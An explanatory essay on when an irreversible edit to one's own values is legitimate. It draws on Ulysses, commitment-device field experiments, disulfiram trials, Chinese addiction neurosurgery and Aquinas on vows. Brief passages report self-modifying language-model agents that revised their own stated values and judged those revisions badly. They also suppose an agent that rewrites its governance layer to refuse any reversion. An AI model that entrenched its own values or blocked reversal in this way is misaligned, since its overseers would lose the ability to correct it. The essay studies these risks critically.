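# Permanent Self-Binding: When Choosing an Irreversible Change to One's Own Values Is Legitimate

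## What it means to bind oneself, and what value editing adds

Self-binding is acting now to restrict what one will later do or want. People do it when they expect to choose badly later. A drinker takes a drug that makes alcohol sickening, and a novice in a religious order vows never to marry. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have written about such cases for decades. A newer question concerns digital minds, meaning minds that run as software, assuming that some of them have the standing to make decisions about themselves. Such a mind might restrict its later self by rewriting what that self cares about, perhaps so thoroughly that the later self could never want its old values back.

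### What Ulysses binds at the mast

The stock example of self-binding is Ulysses in Homer's *Odyssey*, available in English in the online library Perseus. The sorceress Circe warns him that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, and says he may hear it provided nobody else does. So he has his men tie him upright to the mast and orders them to bind him "more tightly still" if he begs to be freed. The men row past with wax in their ears. When Ulysses signals for release, two of them add more rope, and the crew unties him after the song has faded.

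The rope prevents Ulysses from doing things he could otherwise do, such as jumping overboard. His order to the crew suspends their duty to obey him if he tells them to release him. Without that order, the rope would have held him only until he used his authority as captain to have it untied. This second device is now called a Ulysses contract, an agreement that others will hold a person to an earlier decision and ignore a later attempt to cancel it. The idea was familiar in antiquity. Seneca mentions people who know how they behave when ill and give orders in advance that nobody is to obey them then.

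A person can also leave an act open but penalise it. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) describes friends who bet on losing weight or giving up cigarettes, so that anyone who lapses loses money and some respect. Commitment devices are arrangements that remove or penalise a later option but leave the desire for it in place.

Ulysses leaves his desire intact because his plan is to feel the full pull of the song. But people sometimes try to change the desire itself. Schelling lists castration and lobotomy as surgical ways to change a person's motives permanently, and tranquillisers as a milder method. So a person can bind four things: the acts open to them, the penalties for those acts, other people's duty to obey them, and their own wants.

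*Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of Jon Elster's book on the subject, begins with the oddity of wanting fewer options, since most people would rather have more money than less and more careers to choose from than fewer. Schelling's hotel room example shows why someone might. Two travellers correctly predict that they will want to watch the late film tonight. One asks for a room with a television, as people normally would. The other treats the prediction as a warning, so he asks for a room without one and would pay extra to have the set disconnected.

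In the preface to the same book, *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster recalls a friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, telling him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Elster thinks this is too stark but close to the truth, and points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. An apparent case of self-binding may therefore restrict other people as well, or instead.

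### Editing a want directly

Changing one's own desires presupposes having opinions about them. Philosophers since Harry Frankfurt have called a desire about which desires to have a second-order desire. An alcoholic has a first-order desire for a drink, but she may also want to stop wanting drinks, which is a second-order desire. She has few ways to act on it. She can go to meetings or take a different route home, and after enough months of this the craving may or may not weaken.

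A value edit is a direct change to what a mind wants or cares about, and reversion is undoing that change and restoring the earlier values. The philosopher Peter Suber (2002), in *Saving Machines From Themselves*, explains why humans can hardly do either. Human instruments for deep change, mainly drugs and surgery, are crude, and nobody knows well enough where to apply them to get a particular result. An artificial mind would be better placed on the first count. Its whole character depends on its code, and it can change code exactly. (Suber counts a change that another machine makes at one's request as self-modification too, much as a patient makes use of a surgeon.)

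He contrasts a machine with the alcoholic, for whom knowing what to do is easier than having the will to do it day after day. The machine might need immense study to work out which changes to its code would remove the craving, but making them would be closer to clerical work than to a struggle of will.

Self-editing could go wrong when the machine studies itself. Suber expects self-editing machines to have precise tools long before they have precise knowledge of themselves. A machine might soon discover how to lengthen its attention span, but he finds it hard to see how it would discover how to make funnier jokes without a lot of hazardous trial and error. He was imagining source code that the machine could read. Today's language models store what they have learned in billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read like a program, so the gap between tools and self-knowledge is, if anything,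 wider than he supposed.

Recent experiments point the same way. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), language models revised themselves over repeated rounds, and each committed to a change based on a single generated conversation, without allowing for chance variation in its tests. A system that works this way can accumulate changes that it is confident are improvements but that produce no detectable gain, or a net loss. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) comes closer to value editing, because its coding agents could rewrite their own stated values every round, though they could not change certain fixed rules. On a preliminary reading, the value statements grew longer and more specific to the task, and the spread in average scores between agents with different starting values shrank to about a third of its earlier size. A written statement of values is very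 different from a want, and neither experiment is evidence that these systems have wants. The experiments do show that software can already revise a description of what it should care about, and can judge its own revisions badly.

Suber argues that a machine able to edit its own desires will use that power to serve whichever desire is stronger, which may not be the one its better judgement favours. If its wish to quit outweighs its craving, it will delete the craving. But if the craving is stronger, the machine may leave things as they are, or delete the wish to quit, which was only making it feel guilty.

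An ordinary value edit can be easy to undo. The mind could keep a copy of its earlier state or, as Suber suggests, give the change a time limit so that it lapses automatically. An entrenched edit is a value edit that also removes the mind's ability to want to undo it.

### Four senses of "irreversible"

People call all sorts of bindings irreversible, and they mean at least four things by it.

Some changes are impossible to reverse. Lobotomy, as surgeons have practised it, is one example, and a digital mind could make such a change by destroying every saved copy of its earlier self and every record of its former values.

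Sometimes a change could be undone, but nobody is permitted to undo it. Suber argues that if a machine edits itself competently and likes the result, restoring it from a back-up against its will would be as paternalistic as "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim. If the law took that view, the old version could stay intact in storage for ever, but it would be illegal to restore it without the machine's consent.

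Sometimes the later self does not want to go back. The convert in Suber's comparison is content with his new faith, but he could still read something unsettling or fall out with his congregation and come to miss his old faith.

An entrenched edit, if it succeeds, leaves the later self unable to want to change back, whatever happens, including new arguments or disappointment with the result. Probably no engineer could guarantee this.

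The last two are easy to confuse. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) worry about ill-informed users who change their motives and are then unwilling to reverse the change, because the new motives protect themselves. That unwillingness might be mere contentment, which events can disturb, or an inability to want the change reversed. This inability also differs from being unable to carry out a reversal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a self-modifying agent with a layer that governs which edits to itself it accepts. An agent could rewrite that layer to reject every proposal to revert, and still long to revert. That agent has bound its acts but has not made an entrenched edit, which would prevent the longing.

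Familiar cases of self-binding differ in whether and how they are irreversible. Ulysses at the mast is irreversibly bound only in that nobody may release him while the song lasts; he badly wants release, and any sailor could provide it. Disulfiram, the drug that makes drinking unpleasant, is irreversible in none of these senses, since the patient can stop taking it. A lifelong vow is irreversible because nobody may release the monk from it, at least where the religious community grants no release, though he can physically leave and may well want to. An entrenched edit leaves the later self unable to form the wish to reverse it, even if a saved copy exists and everyone else would be happy to restore it.

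That makes the entrenched edit an odd kind of permanence. Every exit may be open, with nobody who wants to use one.

### A temptation, and what happens when it passes

Bindings of conduct have a well-understood justification, which the philosopher Richard Pettigrew sets out with an example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021). At one o'clock, after a morning's work, he would like to spend five minutes on social media. He knows that once he has logged on he will want to stay for thirty, and that after he logs off he will again think five would have been right. His ranking of the three outcomes (five minutes, thirty minutes, or not logging on) depends on the time and on whether he has logged on.

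| Time | If he logs on | If he does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | five, none, thirty | five, none, thirty |
| 1:05 pm | thirty, five, none | five, none, thirty |
| 1:31 pm | five, none, thirty | five, none, thirty |

Suppose he always does what he most prefers at that moment. At 1:00 he logs on to get his five minutes. At 1:05 he prefers thirty, so he stays. He ends up with the outcome he ranked last at 1:00 and will rank last again at 1:31, even though he never acted against his preferences at the time.

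Foresight helps, up to a point. If he predicts at 1:00 how he will choose at 1:05, he sees that logging on really means thirty minutes. Staying off is better than that, so he stays off and gets his second choice. (Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice.)

He can get his first choice by deciding at 12:59 to install an app that logs him off after five minutes. The app is worth installing if the money and trouble it takes matter less to him than having five minutes online instead of none. A person who could resolve at 1:00 to leave at 1:05, and then do it, wouldn't need the app. The app doesn't change his desire, and at 1:05 he still wants to stay online.

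The app looks like an obviously sensible purchase, largely because his original ranking is back at 1:31, as the bottom row of the table shows. That ranking returns once he logs off, with or without the app. He then holds the values the app was meant to serve and can judge whether it served them. If the five-minute limit cut him off in the middle of an urgent exchange with a friend, he can notice that this was a bad result and delete the app. Ulysses is in the same position once his men have untied him.

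Pettigrew suspects that this is part of why people side so readily with the one o'clock self. They are much less sure about changes that last. In his contrasting case, someone has close friends, helps run an evening club for disabled adults, and would rather keep that life than adopt a child. But they know that as a parent they would love the child and prefer to spend their time on the child. The old ranking does not come back, and their second-order preferences change too, so that they will be glad to be a person who puts the child first. Pettigrew draws several problems about autonomy from both kinds of change.

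Still, the parent can have regrets, whereas after an entrenched edit the old ranking never returns and the later self cannot even want it back. The later self may well approve of the change, but that approval would not show that the change was wise, because the edit would have produced it even if the change were a disaster. Suber bluntly observes that if one person makes another vile and makes him like it, the victim will consent retroactively. For Suber, consent counts when it comes before the change.

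Schelling doubts how much later approval proves, even when no one's wants have been edited. He recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which three sailors hold down the pleading Captain Ahab while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab bears no grudge later. Schelling at first thought this was an easy case, since he too would thank the men, but then he wondered what the thanks would prove. He asks whether a grateful patient whose other leg also needed cauterising would withdraw his thanks, for fear that the men would do it again. Ahab's gratitude is weak evidence, but it is better evidence than the contentment of a mind whose edit ruled out any complaint, because Ahab might not have been grateful.

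### Two edits, and the meaning of "trap"

Two imaginary cases recur throughout this report. In the craving edit, a digital mind permanently deletes one harmful craving and cannot come to want it back. In the devotion edit, a digital mind permanently installs devotion to a community, so that it cares about the community above most other things and cannot come to wish it cared less.

Both have counterparts in Bostrom and Shulman's list. They count breaking unwanted habits and addictions among the benefits of easier mental modification, and pressure from employers, religious authorities, political movements or family among the dangers. They are particularly concerned about pressure to adopt extreme loyalty to a faction, which could set off spirals of exaggerated commitment and conflict. Seip's remark about binding others fits the devotion edit well, since a community stands to gain from a member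 who cannot lose their devotion to it.

Removing the craving also affects much less of the mind's judgement than installing the devotion. Without the craving, the mind can still assess its friendships, work and other habits much as it did before, and can ask whether its life has gone better since. The installed devotion will influence how it considers nearly every question, including whether installing the devotion was a good idea. This is a difference of degree, because some cravings also affect many other judgements.

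A trap, in what follows, is a state that holds a person whether or not it serves their considered values, meaning the values they would hold after informed reflection. A person can be happy in a trap. Schelling imagines a smoker who has arranged to pay a forfeit whenever anyone catches him smoking, and who then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. If he must still pay the forfeit, the arrangement has become a trap, though it was a good idea when he made it. Schelling also imagines a way out. If a man has contracted for others to lock him up until he loses weight or sobers up, and he screams for release, somebody should find out why. That inspector could act as a releasing party, a person or body with the authority to end a binding, so that the binding would hold him only while it served the purpose he wanted it for.

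An entrenched edit to a person's values stops their later self from objecting to it, so a check that relies on those objections will never find a problem. Anyone defending such an edit has to find another kind of check or give a reason to think that the person's considered values could never turn against the change. Such a reason is easier to imagine for an edit that removes a craving than for one that secures lifelong devotion.

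## Disulfiram, savings locks and other devices that bind conduct

Disulfiram, sold as Antabuse, makes people ill if they drink. The body normally converts alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and then an enzyme called aldehyde dehydrogenase converts the acetaldehyde into harmless acetate. Disulfiram blocks this enzyme, so acetaldehyde builds up when someone taking it drinks. According to *Use of Pharmacotherapies in the Treatment of Alcohol Use Disorders*, the reaction starts ten to thirty minutes after the drink, with flushing, rapid breathing, dizziness and sometimes chest pain, and is usually worse with more alcohol or more disulfiram. Many people also vomit.

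In 1937 an American physician, E. E. Williams, noticed that workers at a rubber plant that used disulfiram felt ill after drinking alcohol. The review *Disulfiram* recounts that the Danish researchers Erik Jacobsen and Jens Hald were considering the drug as a treatment for intestinal worms in the 1940s. They took some themselves to check that it was safe and discovered by accident that it made them ill when they drank.

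Disulfiram permanently disables the enzyme, so the effect wears off only as the body makes more of it, and a drink can still cause a reaction up to two weeks after the last tablet. Someone who takes a tablet on Monday morning and longs for a drink that night can easily stop the treatment but cannot undo the dose. If they stop the tablets and wait two weeks to drink, the longing may have passed by then.

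In ordinary use, disulfiram makes nobody sick, because the patient knows what a drink would do and doesn't have one. The binding is weak because the patient has to renew it with another tablet every day or so, and may have changed their mind by then. *Comorbidity of Alcoholism and Psychiatric Disorders* describes the reaction to alcohol as both the drug's greatest strength and its greatest weakness, since it is bad enough to stop most people drinking and to make some people stop taking the drug.

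Disulfiram is a commitment device if it leaves the craving alone, and most accounts agree that it does. But *Doctors' views of disulfiram and their response to relapse in alcohol-dependent patients* describes it as an anti-craving drug too, because it also blocks an enzyme that uses up dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in craving. If this effect mattered much for drinking, the drug should help patients whether or not they knew they were taking it, and trials have tested this.

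### Testing a threat

Richard Fuller and colleagues published the largest trial of disulfiram in 1986, and Anton (1995) describes its design in *Disulfiram Treatment of Alcoholism*. Nine Veterans Administration medical centres in the United States randomly assigned 605 men to a normal daily dose of 250 milligrams, a token dose of 1 milligram, or no disulfiram, and followed them for a year. Interviewers who did not know which group a man was in asked him and a friend or relative about his drinking, and the researchers used urine tests to check whether the men were taking their medication. About 19 per cent of the men on the normal dose stayed sober all year, about the same as in the other groups, and the drug did not delay relapse.

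Anton also found that men on the normal dose drank on fewer days, but only among those who drank at some point and kept cooperating with the study. These men were older and more settled than the others who relapsed, and because they selected themselves, the comparison is weak evidence. More tellingly, *Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* (Skinner, Lahmek and colleagues, 2014) reports that only 20 per cent of the men who completed the trial had taken the drug as prescribed, so the trial tested the effect of offering disulfiram to men who mostly did not take it as prescribed.

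Skinner and colleagues also argue that researchers had been testing the drug in the wrong way. In a blinded trial, patients do not know whether they have the real treatment or a dummy, so their expectations are the same in both groups. That is normally an advantage. But if disulfiram works because patients expect to be sick, then patients on a dummy who think it may be disulfiram have the same reason to stay sober. Blinding gives the treatment to both groups. (A patient can also break the blind by taking a sip.)

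The meta-analysis pooled 22 randomised trials with 2,414 patients. It measured effects using Hedges' g, the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A g of about 0.5 counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one.

| Trials | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.82 |
| Blinded | 0.01 | −0.29 to 0.32 |
| Open-label (patients knew what they were taking) | 0.70 | 0.46 to 0.93 |
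| Open-label, with someone supervising the tablets | 0.82 | 0.59 to 1.05 |
| Open-label, unsupervised | 0.26 | −0.02 to 0.53 |

The effect in the blinded trials was almost exactly zero, which counts against the drug usefully reducing craving for alcohol and is what the threat theory predicts. We would also expect this result if the drug were useless and the open-label trials were biased, because patients who know they are getting a real treatment may try harder or underreport their drinking. The quality of the trials doesn't settle which explanation is right. Skinner and colleagues scored each trial on six criteria, and none met more than four, while six met none. They also found signs that some unfavourable trials had gone unpublished, although correcting for this only lowered the overall estimate to 0.47.

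The supervised trials are the best reason to believe that disulfiram works. It did better in eight of the ten trials that supervised both groups, which suggests that the attention patients get from supervision doesn't explain all of its benefit. One of these trials was by Jonathan Chick and colleagues, whose paper is also called *Disulfiram Treatment of Alcoholism* (1992). They gave 126 patients either disulfiram or vitamin C for six months, with someone each patient had nominated supervising them. An assessor who did not know which treatment each patient was taking judged that patients on disulfiram had gained an average of 100 sober days, against 69 for those on vitamin C.

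Opinion on disulfiram is not completely settled. A 2023 review, *Medications for the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence*, repeats the finding that the drug works best under supervision, but adds that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality found the evidence insufficient. A reasonable reading is that disulfiram helps drinkers who have someone to watch them take it and does little for others.

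Someone who watches a patient take disulfiram has a role like that of Ulysses' crew, but with less power. A husband can notice that his wife has skipped her tablet, but he can't make her swallow it. Psychiatric directives go further and can authorise doctors to treat a patient who objects. An implant could instead make one decision last for months. *Medications for Treating Alcoholism* reported in the 1990s that attempts at this had not succeeded, though the 2023 review still lists an implant among the forms in which doctors use the drug.

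Doctors also prescribe disulfiram for a short period before a foreseeable temptation, such as a family holiday. Like Ulysses, these patients bind themselves only until the danger passes.

### Savings accounts, cigarettes and rickshaws

Economists have run field experiments with other commitment devices. Unlike most of the drug trials, these experiments have the advantage of measuring who wants to be bound. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen customers a savings account that locked their money until they reached a date or savings goal they had picked. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so the only reason to want it was the lock. Of the customers offered the account, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings in the group that received the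 offer, including those who turned it down, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

Women whose survey answers suggested that they were impatient about the present but patient about the future were more likely to open an account, so the lock appealed to some of the people it was meant for. But the lock only restricted withdrawals, and roughly half of those who opened an account put in little or nothing after the first deposit.

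Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered Filipino smokers a harsher contract. Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Only 11 per cent of the smokers offered the contract signed it. Smokers who were offered it, whether or not they signed, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers in the control group, and the difference remained in a surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake.

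The three-point effect looks small because it averages in the people who refused the contract. If the offer did nothing for them, about three in every eleven signers gave up smoking who otherwise would not have, which is a good result for a programme that costs almost nothing. But about two thirds of the signers, all of them volunteers, failed to quit and lost their deposits, so they were still smoking and had less money.

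In *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019), Frank Schilbach offered 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai a choice between unconditional payments and payments that depended on arriving sober, as measured by a breath test. Over three weeks, most of the men were willing to give up a substantial amount of money to have their pay depend on sobriety. Drivers randomly assigned to sobriety payments drank less during the day but about the same amount overall, having mostly moved their drinking to the evening. They did not earn noticeably more, but they saved about 50 per cent more. The men seem to have recognised that a constraint would help them, since they were willing to pay for one and it did them some good, although it did not make them drink less overall.

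*When Commitment Fails* (Anett John, 2020) reports worrying results from a savings product with regular instalments, offered to low-income people in the Philippines. Clients chose both their savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. On average the product increased bank savings by a lot, but 55 per cent of clients defaulted and paid the penalty they had set. John's preferred explanation is that they knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it, so they chose penalties too small to keep them to the plan. In her data, the people who seemed to understand their own weakness best were less likely to sign up, and less likely to default if they did.

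This is awkward for self-binding in general, because people need to know themselves fairly well to choose a binding that will hold, and those who most need one may not. John's result could be taken as an argument for stronger penalties or, carried far enough, for removing the option of failure altogether. But a stronger penalty costs more when it fails. If a penalty ten times larger had kept half of John's defaulters going, the other half would have paid ten times as much. Missing a payment can also be a sensible decision. A client who stops paying instalments because her child has fallen ill looks the same in the bank's records as one who stops from weakness of will.

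### Drugs that weaken the want

Naltrexone acts on the desire to drink rather than on drinking itself. It blocks the receptors through which the body's own opioids make drinking pleasant, so a drink becomes less rewarding and, in time, less tempting. In an early double-blind trial, Joseph Volpicelli and colleagues gave naltrexone or a placebo to 70 male veterans for twelve weeks alongside intensive rehabilitation. Those on naltrexone reported less craving, drank on fewer days and were less likely to relapse fully. Naltrexone can outperform a placebo in a blinded trial because, unlike disulfiram, its effect does not depend on patients knowing they are taking it.

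Disulfiram leaves the patient craving alcohol, but on the evidence so far it works better than naltrexone, which reduces the craving. In the open-label trials that Skinner and colleagues pooled, disulfiram beat naltrexone by 0.77 standard deviations. In one of them, 100 alcohol-dependent men took one drug or the other under supervision for a year, and 82 per cent of those on disulfiram avoided relapse, against 42 per cent of those on naltrexone. The comparison slightly favours disulfiram, because supervision is what it needs most. Still, giving patients a good reason not to drink seems to help more than modestly reducing their craving.

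The newest candidates are the GLP-1 drugs, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity and which some patients said had made them less interested in alcohol. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), by Christian Hendershot and colleagues, compared weekly injections of one of these drugs with a placebo in 48 people. Those on semaglutide craved alcohol less, had fewer drinks on the days when they drank, and cut down faster on days of heavy drinking. They did not have more days without a drink, and their average intake across all days did not fall significantly, so the drug seems to have weakened their desire for alcohol without removing it.

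The evidence is still limited. According to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*, a review from May 2026, journals had published only three randomised trials of GLP-1 drugs in people with drinking problems. In the largest, of exenatide, only 58 of 127 patients finished, and the drug did not reduce heavy drinking overall. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, an editorial from September 2026, reports that further semaglutide trials also found reductions, though not on the same measures each time. It also discusses whether the drugs work by changing the brain's response to reward, by causing weight loss, or by making patients feel unwell. If they work mainly by making patients feel unwell, semaglutide would be a milder version of disulfiram and would not change the desire to drink.

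The results also come from people who were taking the drug, so they don't show whether the craving returns after the last injection. In the nearest evidence, which concerns food, John Wilding and colleagues (2022) followed people for a year after they stopped taking semaglutide for obesity and found that they had regained about two thirds of the weight they had lost. Alcohol might be different, but nothing so far suggests that the drug changes a desire in a way that lasts after people stop taking it.

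Anti-craving drugs have one advantage over disulfiram as a form of self-binding. Craving tempts a patient on disulfiram to skip a tablet, whereas an effective anti-craving drug weakens that motive for stopping. But each dose wears off, so a patient who stops treatment for another reason, such as side effects or boredom, will get the old desire back and can reconsider.

### Destroying part of the reward system

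An operation for opioid addiction is the closest that doctors have come in recent decades to permanently editing values on a large scale. The surgeon destroys part of the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the front of the brain that helps make rewards attractive. *Neurosurgical treatment for addiction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) traces the operation's spread in China. A hospital in Xi'an began performing it in 2000, after damage to the same region had made rats and monkeys less eager for morphine. In 2003 its surgeons published results for 28 patients, with relapse rates of 8 per cent within a month, 39 per cent between one and six months, and 58 per cent after more than six months.

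These figures were not impressive, but private hospitals saw a business opportunity, and some began to offer the operation with little experience of brain surgery. By the end of 2004, at least 1,000 registered patients had had it. Patients soon complained of serious side effects. In November 2004, China Central Television interviewed 50 people who had had the operation two to eight months earlier at one hospital in Guangdong. Of the 50, 44 were still off drugs, but 26 of those 44 had significant side effects. It is hard to know what caused either result, because 42 of the 44 were also taking naltrexone.

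That month the Ministry of Health halted the surgery as a medical service but still allowed supervised research, and it asked for studies of how earlier patients had fared. Ma and colleagues blame the lack of controlled trials, the profit motive, and hospital ethics committees that were a formality in some places.

*Long-Term Changes in the Personality and Psychopathological Profile of Opiate Addicts* (Ge, Chang and colleagues, 2013) gives the most detailed account of what happened to patients. It follows 60 people who had the operation in Xi'an in 2003 and 2004. The surgeon guided an electrode into the nucleus accumbens on each side of the brain, warmed the spot to 45°C as a test, and watched for an abnormal reaction. If there was none, he heated it to 80°C for a minute, which killed about 200 cubic millimetres of tissue on each side.

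 That is a piece about the size of a pea on each side of the brain.

Five years later, 27 of the 57 patients the researchers could count had never gone back to opioids. Nearly all the relapses came in the first two years. A national survey sampled 150 of the 1,167 people who had had the surgery across China and found that half were still off drugs. Neither figure has a comparison group. *A Randomized Blinded Trial of Nucleus Accumbens Ablation* (Wang, Chang and Adler, 2012) compared four ways of making the lesion, but it did not include patients who had no surgery.

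In the Xi'an study, 29 of the 57 patients reported side effects that persisted for a time. Twelve had trouble remembering new events, eleven had a weaker sense of smell, and ten had lost motivation, acting with less purpose and responding less to what went on around them. Most of these problems started about two weeks after the operation and faded over two years. Two people had weakened motivation for three years or more, and one still had a reduced sex drive at the end. All of them called their side effects tolerable. That is mildly reassuring, but losing motivation may also make a person less able to care about side effects.

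The timing matters to anyone who hopes to test an edit before making it permanent, because the surgeon's trial heating could reveal an immediate bad reaction but not a loss of motivation that took two weeks to appear.

Lesion size also mattered. Patients who stayed off opioids had larger lesions on average than those who relapsed, about 220 cubic millimetres against 185, and patients with side effects had larger lesions than those without, about 229 against 175. Destroying more tissue removed more of the craving but also caused more side effects. More precise surgery may weaken this link. In Wang and colleagues' trial, about three quarters of patients in two of the groups stayed off drugs, against about 30 per cent in the other two, yet rates of neuropsychological side effects did not differ significantly among the four groups.

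Neurosurgeons disagree about how bad the episode was. Sun, Nuttin and colleagues (2025), in the editorial *The Perils of Ablative Stereotactic Radiosurgery for the Nucleus Accumbens*, describe several thousand patients, catastrophic personality changes and a blanket ban. The survey counted 1,167 patients and the ministry allowed research, so the editorial exaggerates at least in places. Its claims of severe and lasting injury rest largely on press reports. The evidence for milder effects comes from the hospital that performed the operations and from patients' own reports. John Adler, who signed the editorial, had co-written both of the more favourable studies.

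Levin-Carrion, Riestra and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring reward in addiction*, conclude from a systematic review that irreversible lesions need stronger evidence and a higher ethical bar than deep brain stimulation, in which doctors can adjust or switch off the current from an implanted electrode. They note that a few surgeons still perform the lesion operation, and describe a study in which patients' appetite, weight and sexual drive rose after it. Even where the surgery worked, then, it changed other desires.

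Small studies of stimulation have had results at least as good. In *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens*, 12 of 20 people (60 per cent) with treatment-resistant heroin addiction stayed off the drug for five years. That study had no control group either, and the difference between 60 and 47 per cent means little in such small samples. But there is no sign that the operation's permanence made it work better.

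The surgery permanently destroyed brain tissue, yet about half the patients returned to opioids. Marriage seems to have mattered too, since 85 per cent of those who stayed off drugs had been married before the operation, against 47 per cent of the rest. Patients could also regret agreeing to surgery. In Russia, where a St Petersburg institute offered a different brain operation for addiction, a former patient sued over side effects and won, and the authorities stopped the procedure in 2002. An entrenched edit would have to permanently remove both the craving and any wish to have it back, which none of these operations did.

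### Mistakes that nobody can report

Researchers know how often advance choices go wrong largely because the people who made them could still object. John could count the savers who defaulted, the Veterans Administration could test urine for missed tablets, and patients in Guangdong could tell journalists about their side effects. Some of these people were tempted, while others had learned something about their lives since choosing. Lifetime gambling bans and sterilisation, which some people come to regret, raise the same difficulty over a longer period.

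Entrenched edits would leave no such count. If a thousand digital minds made the craving edit, and a hundred of them lost with it a pleasure or a kind of curiosity that they valued, still none would ask to reverse it. The edit would benefit all of them by sparing them the nightly struggle of a disulfiram patient, but it would also remove the evidence about which of them should not have made it.

The human experiments can't supply the missing number. They measure how well people predict conflicts between their plans and their desires, and an entrenched edit leaves no such conflict to predict. Their finding that people often foresee a temptation but misjudge its strength still applies, and it is a reason to doubt that being able to delete a craving would make a mind judge it perfectly.

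Someone could still look for harm in other ways. As well as checking whether patients were off heroin, Ge and colleagues measured their personality, depression and quality of life before surgery and again five years later. The same approach could work for the craving edit, which leaves most of the mind's judgement alone. It would hardly work for the devotion edit, which would bias the answers.

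## Religious and marital vows

A nun who vows lifelong chastity adds an obligation to her intention to remain chaste. She normally owes that obligation to someone, who can usually release her from it, directly or through a representative. The vow does not physically stop her from leaving her convent or taking a lover, and no drug will make her ill if she breaks it.

Alida Liberman's *On the Rationality of Vow-Making* compares vows with two weaker commitments, intentions and resolutions. Someone who intends to go to a concert tonight can drop the plan because they are tired. Someone who has resolved not to drink for a month should turn down an excellent wine at dinner, but may accept champagne from a friend's mother if refusing would deeply offend her. Someone who has vowed not to drink should refuse the champagne too. Liberman defines a vow as a resolution that allows no excuses, apart from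 accidents and cases where keeping it becomes impossible.

Liberman doubts that every vow has a recipient. New doctors take the Hippocratic Oath before they have any patients, and future patients cannot accept it. Some people vow to stay sober and tell nobody. To show why a recipient matters, she imagines Alma, a graduate student tempted to drop out. If Alma and her friend Bart have promised each other not to quit before their exams, she wrongs him by quitting. If she has only made a private vow to finish, quitting may be weak or foolish, but it wrongs no one. Liberman concludes that a private vow creates a rational requirement, much as a plan does, but need not create a moral duty.

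### Giving the tree with its fruit

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas thinks a vow is a promise to God. In the *Summa Theologiae*, translated on New Advent as *Question 88. Vows*, he says a vow requires deliberation, a decision, and a promise that completes it. In his view, deciding to do a good thing does not begin it, but promising to do it does, just as a man begins to plough by stretching out his hand to the plough.

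In the strict sense of the word, a vow must concern something good that the person is not already bound to do. Nobody can vow to sin, and it would be silly to vow to die, since that will happen anyway. Aquinas thinks vows about useless things deserve ridicule. He also discusses Jephthah, who in the Book of Judges vows to sacrifice whatever first comes out of his house to meet him if he wins a battle. His daughter comes out first. Aquinas quotes a verdict he attributes to Jerome, that Jephthah was foolish to make the vow and wicked to keep it. Liberman uses the same story to argue that a vow can be irrational from the start if it carries a serious risk of requiring something the person believes to be wrong.

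Suppose two people fast on the same days, one because she has vowed to and the other because he chooses to each time. Aquinas thinks her fasts are worth more, for three reasons. The vow makes them acts of worship as well as self-restraint. She also gives God more, because she gives up the power to do otherwise in future. Following Anselm, Aquinas compares this to giving a tree with its fruit rather than only the fruit. And the vow keeps her will fixed on the good between fasts, while his is fixed only during them.

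The comparison of a vow to giving away a tree along with its fruit only works if someone receives the gift. Without a recipient, a person who gives up the power to do otherwise has only lost options, and would need another reason to want that. It also matters who the recipient is. Aquinas says that we make promises to other people for their benefit, but that a vow to God benefits the person who makes it, since God needs nothing. A human community does gain from its members' devotion, so it may encourage vows that are bad for the people who make them.

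Aquinas also notes that sinning with an obstinate mind makes the sin worse. On his account, then, permanence makes a good commitment better and a bad one worse, so a person has to know in advance whether the commitment is good.

Aquinas considers the objection that people do things grudgingly when they have to do them. He replies that the necessity a vow creates differs from coercion because it comes from the person's own will, and so brings joy to people who are well disposed. He also says that someone who comes to dislike the act but still wants to keep the vow deserves more credit than someone who does the same thing without a vow. He compares the danger of breaking a vow to that of falling off a horse, which is no reason not to ride. So when he says that a vow fixes the will immovably, he can't mean that the person will never want anything else. If they change their mind and act on it,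 they are at fault.

### Who may cancel a vow

Aquinas compares a vow to a law that people make for themselves. Laws are designed for most cases, so someone needs the authority to decide when a law should not apply. A vow can turn out to be harmful, useless or an obstacle to something better, because nobody can foresee every circumstance when making it. The Church can then dispense the person from the vow, which ends the obligation, or commute it, which replaces the obligation with another.

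Aquinas holds that a person who has made a vow may not usually decide alone whether it still binds them. A vow is a promise to God, and the recipient of a promise decides whether to accept what is promised. In the Church, a prelate (a senior cleric such as a bishop) stands in God's place. But the prelate can't cancel vows as he pleases. If he has no apparent reason for releasing someone from a vow to enter religious life, that person still sins by not keeping it. If there is real doubt about the vow, the person can rely on his decision. They may follow their own judgement only if what they vowed is clearly wrong and they cannot reach a prelate. Similarly, a superior should decide about vows to fast or go without sleep, because people easily misjudge what is good for themselves. But someone whom such a vow is plainly harming should stop if no superior is available.

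This describes a releasing party fairly completely, with a test for whether to release someone, a presumption in favour of keeping the vow, and an exception for emergencies. The obvious weakness is that an official of the institution that benefits from the vow makes the decision, and may prefer to keep the member.

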